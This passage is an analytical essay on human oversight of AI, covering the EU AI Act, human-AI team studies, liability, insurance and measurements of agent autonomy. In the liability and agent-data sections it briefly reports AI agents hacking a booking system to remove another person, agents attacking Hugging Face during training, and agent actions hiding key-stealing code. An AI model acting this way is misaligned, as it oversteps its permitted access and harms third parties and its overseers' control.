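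Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses of AI. Cooley, a law firm, lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among them, along with AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys. Most share trading, coding and customer service falls outside these categories. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own safety laws, and Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, added machinery to this group. It also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for other products whose own laws protect people at least as well.

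The amendments delayed the rules as well. The deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. A system already on the market by the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. That gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then change little.

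### Can the supervisor do the job?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that the evidence suggests people can't supervise algorithms as the policies expect. Green also argues that the policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a named supervisor gives a false sense of security and lets both the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility.

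The largest early test of human–AI teams supports the first point for some tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as with a human in the loop.

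The average matters less for the law than how the results varied with whether people or the AI performed better. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
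|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, they changed at least four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

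A presence rule written when people are better than the software can thus start to do harm once the software overtakes them, unless somebody changes the rule. The experiments from 2020 to 2023 involved much weaker AI than today's, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis that adds studies automatically, found the same pattern. It puts the gap between human–AI combinations and the better of the two alone at g = −0.35. The margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so the gap has not clearly widened, but it has not closed.

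European Commission researchers had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, the kind of work Article 14 covers. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. One likely reason is that discrimination shows up as a pattern over many applicants, while a supervisor sees one at a time.

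Most of this evidence comes from experiments with artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. A participant with nothing at stake may check less carefully than a loan officer who could lose her job, although radiologists also make mistakes when they are given wrong prompts.

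The best defence of oversight rules is that supervision works under certain conditions, which the law can require. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) names three: errors must be detectable, the supervisor must be able to recognise them, and stepping in must help. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, met them by accident. Its software for screening reports of child neglect miscalculated some risk scores, and a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Staff could also consult the family's records and the caller's account, which the error had not affected.

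An article in The Parliament Magazine says that oversight often fails, and describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even over several rounds. It concludes that the AI Act should require companies to test the people who supervise their AI. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans their screeners watch. A lender could plant 100 known errors among its real cases. If staff caught 70, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take about nine percentage points. The test would also show which correct cases staff changed by mistake.

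Green would go further for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its oversight works, and the public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. The burden of proof would fall on those who want the change, as it does when European aviation regulators consider flights with a lone pilot. These requirements would be expensive for small agencies and might leave them relying on unaided human decisions that are worse than the software's. Article 14 falls between the two positions. It requires companies to make supervision possible but does not set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

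### The nearest person takes the blame

A human supervisor may be useful to a company even if he catches no errors. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The worker takes the blame for a failure he could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blocked filter set off a shutdown, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level. They relied on a reading that stayed high, concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and headlines blamed human error. But managers had known about the blockages for weeks, and the control room's designers had assumed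 that people would rarely need to intervene.

Elish saw the same danger after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and only the driver was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but American crash investigators had also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

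A company can shift blame to a supervisor more often than it can shift financial losses. If a supervisor who catches no errors takes on 20% of a $200,000 loss, and the software errs once in 1,000 cases, he saves the company $40 per case, so it may be worth paying him $30 per case. But employers normally have to pay for their own employees' carelessness, so this saving arises mainly when the supervisor is independent or carries separate insurance, as many doctors and lawyers do. With ordinary employees, the company instead shifts disgrace and sometimes prosecution. Article 14 does not settle who should be blamed if a supervisor with a stop button fails to press it in time.

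### Making software makers pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs on a remote server. Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

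Outsiders find it hard to prove that an AI product is defective, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product is defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people sue over carelessness involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

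The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's airfare or a wrongly refused loan, so it leaves out much of the harm in lending and customer service. The meaning of "defective" is also uncertain for software that works unsupervised. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Missing a cancer on a mammogram doesn't by itself prove that software is defective, because radiologists miss cancers too. Courts will have to decide whether to compare the software with an average radiologist, a careful one or other software.

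California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, in force since January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq. The law creates no new duty to pay. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, and the company may still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

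Existing law is harder to apply to AI agents that hack other people's computers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else. American hacking law generally requires intent, and nobody may have intended this break-in. The same gap became more serious in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a training run.

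Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded on 1 October 2026 with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a misdiagnosed patient. The similarly named AI AGENT Act is separate and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), does not settle who pays when an agent acts without authorisation.

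Between required human oversight and liability, liability may be the only practical choice for agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents act so fast and so often that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI to watch AI (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Requiring a person to approve every action would effectively ban many agents. A duty to have reasonable safeguards lets a company choose among a sandbox, automatic monitoring and human review of the few most important steps.

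### Contracts that move the bill

Developers can use contracts to shift some liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that such terms push liability onto companies that have little ability to test or repair the model.

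A contract of this kind shifts part of the loss from the developer to the customer, which gives the customer more reason to keep a supervisor and the developer less reason to lower the error rate. A large bank might negotiate a lower price or a guarantee in return, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the terms. Since the clinic can't inspect the model, its only remaining precaution is to check the output.

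These contracts don't bind people who didn't sign them. An injured outsider can still sue the developer, though the customer may have agreed to reimburse it. In the EU, a company can't use a contract to avoid product liability to the injured person. In California, a federal court let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, was itself liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's draft *AI LEAD Act* would create separate liability for developers and deployers, and one of its titles deals with "unconscionable liability limitations".

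The risk of lawsuits against makers may also keep human supervision in place, as it may have done with PACCAR's observer in Aurora's trucks. Once strict product liability applies to software in Europe, makers may have more reason to require human review in their terms of use, even where the customer would like to drop it.

### What insurers will cover

A company can insure itself against rare, large losses, but several American insurers have sought to exclude losses involving AI. By November 2025, W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked state regulators to approve such exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its own. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, has offered optional wording that removes generative AI claims from a business's general liability policy.

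Other companies sell AI cover separately. The German reinsurer Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover for mistakes by AI tools such as chatbots, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard and links insurance to the result.

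These insurers have few past claims to learn from, so they rely mainly on testing. Armilla assesses a model first and covers losses if it performs worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would not necessarily have covered Moffatt's claim, because a chatbot can give one wrong answer and still be 95% accurate. The business has to budget for the expected 5% of errors itself.

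When errors are rare and expensive, testing leaves the expected loss very uncertain. If the clinic's software gets 1,000 test cases right, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3% under the 3/p rule. At $200,000 per error, the expected loss could be as much as $600 a case, or it could be only $20. An insurer would lose its customers if it charged $600 but might lose its capital if it charged $20. Insurers with little data on a customer, such as a new driver, normally rely on the records of similar customers, but a new AI model may not resemble any model with a claims history.

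Shared software also makes AI harder to insure. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and would rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clinics use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer would owe $1 billion once in a hundred years on average. This gives insurers a good reason to exclude AI or to cap each policy at a low amount, whatever the average error rate.

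If a company needs insurance, an exclusion in the policy can keep a person involved as firmly as a law can, as with hospitals and the radiologist's signature. But an insurer can change its terms as evidence arrives, without waiting for a legislature. Waymo's record of injury claims over 25 million miles is the kind of evidence insurers can use, and few other users of AI have anything similar.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a proposal discussed in Washington to make insurance against catastrophic losses compulsory and model it on the Price-Anderson Act. That law, passed in 1957, requires operators of nuclear plants to buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, and it caps what they owe in total. A shared fund would give AI companies a reason to watch one another's safety. However, a cap would weaken their incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because others would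 have to pay the costs above it.

### What liability did to implants and small aircraft

Hawley predicted that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" if they were liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Nobody has yet measured this effect for AI, but economists have studied what happened to other technologies when liability rose or fell, with mixed results.

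Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited how much patients could win in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. After the limits took effect, patents on medical devices fell, mostly among inventors in those states and most sharply in the fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who feared lawsuits had apparently been willing to pay for devices that made treatment safer. Liability therefore encouraged new technology in this case, though patent counts can't show whether patients came to less harm.

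A second study by Galasso and Luo found the opposite. Around 1990, after the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a little of the material. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Suppliers that earned very little from implants but faced enormous claims stopped selling to implant makers. Patents on implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most of these lawsuits.

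Liability can change how manufacturers behave, as small aircraft show. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and blamed the fall on lawsuits over old planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, then resumed production. Fuel prices and a glut of used aircraft had also hurt sales, and output never returned to its old level.

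Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after they passed the 18-year limit, beyond which owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. Accidents became less likely after the limit, apparently because pilots took more care when they would bear more of the cost. This shows that making one party pay can lead another to take less care. It doesn't show that manufacturers' liability made new aircraft less safe, because the study concerned old aircraft whose design was already fixed.

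Liability can therefore slow deployment, improve safety or do both, depending on whether the party that pays can reduce the risk and earns enough from the product to stay in the market. Waymo controls its cars and collects the fares, so heavy liability mostly gives it a reason to drive more safely. A company that rents out a general-purpose model for a few cents a task is closer to DuPont. If it had to pay for every misdiagnosis, it might forbid medical use altogether, which would prevent those errors but also deprive hospitals of the tool. If it paid nothing, only the hospitals would have a reason to look for faults, and they can't see inside the model.

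None of these studies measured how long companies kept a person watching a machine. The EU directive may let researchers study this, because similar software will fall under different rules depending on whether it was sold before or after 9 December 2026. They could compare how much human review the makers require for each version. The comparison would be imperfect because the older law may already have covered some software, and makers might require less review of newer software simply because it is usually better.

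## What data covering many industries show

No statistical office records when an industry stops supervising a machine. The closest thing to a measurement across many fields is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined what its customers' AI agents do and how closely people watch them. Researchers have also measured how long a task AI can complete, how many businesses use it, and in which occupations people delegate work to it.

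### A million actions by AI agents

An agent acts by calling tools, for example to run a command, look up a customer's record or send a message. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, and had Claude label each one. Nearly 50% were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each made up no more than a few percent.

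Counting tool calls exaggerates programming's lead, because a coding agent may edit and test the same file dozens of times. If a coding job took 50 calls and any other job took five, software could make up half the calls but only about 9% of the jobs.

According to Claude's labels, 73% of the calls had some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved. But it sometimes reported a person where there was none, for example when an agent was only analysing a message somebody had written. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and at least a quarter of the calls probably ran with nobody involved at that moment. A person may still have checked some of the results later, where Anthropic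 couldn't see it.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a job with many actions is more likely to include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that was irreversible. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, where their share would be much higher than 0.8%.

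Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent follows explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it works independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
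| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. The key-stealing code is one of them, though the researchers believe that many actions of this kind were security tests. The break-even rule predicts that such groups will be rare, because a larger loss per error makes a supervisor more worthwhile. But the scores are one model's rough ratings, which the researchers trust for comparing actions and not as absolute measurements. Cryptocurrency trading's risk score of 2.2 seems oddly low, since a bad trade loses real money, and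 Anthropic can't tell whether the trades actually took place.

People were also less involved in more complex tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving every step takes more work when there are more steps, so supervision can decrease on the tasks where the agent has the most chances to make mistakes.

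### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

To study whole sessions, the researchers used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asks permission before each action by default, but users can let it run without approvals. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it next stops. The two trends would make sense together if users are moving from in the loop to on the loop, because someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one.

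There are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder work, which needs more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the data. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often users caught errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but nobody counted the errors they let through.

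The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Like a robotaxi's requests for remote help, these stops protect the user only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

Anthropic concludes that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its data show that many users stop approving each step, but the study did not measure harm, so it doesn't show whether the work is as safe afterwards. The researchers also warn that software work is unusually easy to supervise. Where checking takes as much expertise as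 doing the work, they expect the move away from approving each step to be slower or to take another form.

The study covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. A later report from Anthropic analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. It adds newer evidence about programming but doesn't update the comparison between fields.

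### Why a 27-hour task is not a 27-hour run

The February study argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Meanwhile, METR estimated that a leading Claude model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

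METR's estimates have since risen a lot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

These hours measure the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

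Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working six times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, about as long as the longest Claude Code turns, which last 45 minutes. The difference between five hours and 45 minutes is therefore poor evidence of an overhang, and Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable. Its better evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that habit and trust mattered as well as ability. That trend partly reversed after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

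A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for removing a supervisor. With a catch rate of 70%, the break-even rule says that checking such work pays whenever a failure costs more than about three times as much as the check. The curve METR fits has roughly the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, which makes k equal to 1. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to estimate them. So a long horizon at 50% is compatible with a very short one at the reliability that most unsupervised work requires.

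Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

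METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes supervision necessary. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin goes too far in dismissing the benchmark almost entirely, since it tracks steady improvement. But in terms of the break-even rule, it provides some information about the error rate and almost none about the loss from an error.

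Results on real work are lower than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because tasks are measured by how long they take a person, and METR's recruits, who arrive without context, may need several hours for what a company's own expert does in one. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure for vague or impossible requests. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

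AI researchers let agents run unwatched even though the agents are only modestly reliable. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's November figures, reports that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of agent work a day, so a researcher who spent eight hours only checking it could give each hour of work about ten minutes. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

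The same agents failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's researchers evidently accept this, probably because a failed experiment usually just wastes some computing time and they can check the result before relying on it. The work is also expensive, as the median researcher's usage would cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. In this setting, how much the agents are allowed to do alone depends less on how often they fail than on how little harm a failure does.

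### What business surveys count

Unlike Anthropic's data, business surveys use representative samples, but they ask whether a firm uses AI, not whether anyone supervises it. The main one in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects answers every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau widened its question in November 2025 from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function, so part of the rise since earlier surveys comes from the wording.

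Your AI Reference (2026) cites bureau figures of 39.7% for the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% for finance and insurance. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same survey's national results, also lists professional services and education among the leaders, with agriculture, transport and construction behind.

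This ranking is a poor guide to unsupervised work, because a sector can have many users of AI and very little autonomy, or the reverse. Transport is near the bottom, yet it includes driverless taxis and metro trains. The survey counts firms, so a haulage company with three lorries has the same weight in the results as a robotaxi fleet. In the leading sectors, much of the AI use is writing, analysing documents and searching for information, and an employee usually reads the output before using it.

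A special supplement to the survey comes closer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in a business function. Of these firms, 66% used it solely to augment tasks, meaning that it helped people do their work instead of taking it over. That leaves at most about 6% of all American firms using it in any other way.

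Even this doesn't measure supervision. A firm may hand a whole task to AI and still have a person approve every result, as Doctronic did in Utah for at least seven months. A spam filter only helps an office worker, yet it runs unsupervised. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that AI-related job cuts occurred in only 2% of firms. They were more common where firms used AI in more functions and invested more in it, but not where employees used it for more of their tasks. This may reflect a difference between giving workers a tool and rebuilding a process around AI, but it is a correlation, and supervisors may be among the last people to lose their jobs.

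European surveys have the same limitation. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten employees which kinds of AI they use, including machines that move based on their own decisions, but not whether a person watches those machines. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that, among European workers, the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could affect strongly predicts who uses it, after allowing for workers' other characteristics. Some people used it even in the least exposed fifth of occupations.

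### Testing the factors statistically

A proper test would compare the removal of supervisors across industries with the consequences of errors, licensing, regulation and the risk of lawsuits. Published studies mostly test whether people use AI where it is capable, which is easier. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scored how far AI's ability to do each occupation's tasks had advanced, then compared the scores with workers' reported use across 511 occupations. The advance in capability alone explained half of the variation in use. The other half could reflect licensing, liability and the other factors above, as well as errors in the scores and the survey.

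Running cost explains little of the remaining variation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined business use of Claude through the API and found that, among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher running cost went with 0.29% less use. It treats this result as preliminary and concludes that other factors matter more. Running cost affects whether a firm automates a task at all, but it isn't part of the break-even rule for supervising the task.

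Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, come closer to measuring autonomy. They looked for tasks that people had set up an agent to perform, which takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question. To find these tasks, they used skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job and which users share on GitHub. They began with about 3.8 million files and kept the 887,568 that were in English, related to work and detailed enough to use. They used software to convert each file's description and each of 17,951 official task descriptions into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how closely the files matched the tasks. Finally, they averaged the results for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to the occupation's most important tasks.

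The resulting index correlates more closely with what AI can technically do than with people's use of chatbots. It rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as pay rises among those that require a master's degree or more. Technical capability can't explain the fall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the highest-paid work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals can choose how fast to turn their own work into instructions for a machine.

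Doctors and lawyers belong to this group, so their licences and the harm their errors can cause could also explain the drop. The study measures neither, so it can't separate these explanations. The people who publish skill files are also mostly technically skilled early adopters, so an agent that works well for a surgeon's assistant may never be posted on GitHub. Skill files also don't show whether a person approves each of the agent's steps.

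Comparing the same occupation in different industries removes some of these differences. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) makes this comparison to test whether occupations that mostly involve carrying out tasks, rather than judging results, shrank more in industries that already used AI before generative AI arrived. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated effect was negative across industries but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.203), and it was close to zero within broader sectors. The design deliberately removes the influence of anything that stays the same for an occupation across industries, including licensing, so it can't test whether licensing slows automation. It also can't separate AI use from the general use of digital technology.

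The study also shows how little a comparison of industries can reveal, because its adoption data vary across only 19 sectors. With so few data points, a factor must have a correlation of about 0.46 with the outcome, and so explain about a fifth of the variation by itself, before researchers can distinguish it from chance at the usual 5% level. Regulation, the consequences of errors and union strength could each matter a good deal and still fail that test. They also tend to occur together, as in airline cockpits, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

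*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how liability rules in different countries affect whether firms preserve people's ability to take over from AI, using figures from earlier research for five occupations. For software, it assumes that 30% of the AI's output is faulty, based on studies of security flaws in generated code. For mammography, it draws on an experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly with a correct AI suggestion and only 19.8% with a wrong one. These figures make the model more realistic, but nobody has compared its predictions with what firms in those countries did.

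None of these studies measures whether people stopped supervising AI, and none tests whether regulation, licensing, the consequences of errors or the risk of litigation affects that. The Census Bureau could fill part of the gap by asking in its survey whether a person checks the AI's output before it takes effect, afterwards, or not at all. The question would need to cover particular tasks, since one hospital may let software screen eyes unsupervised but have a doctor sign off on every chest scan. With several years of answers, researchers could see whether supervision ended sooner in places that changed a licensing or liability rule than in places that kept the old one.
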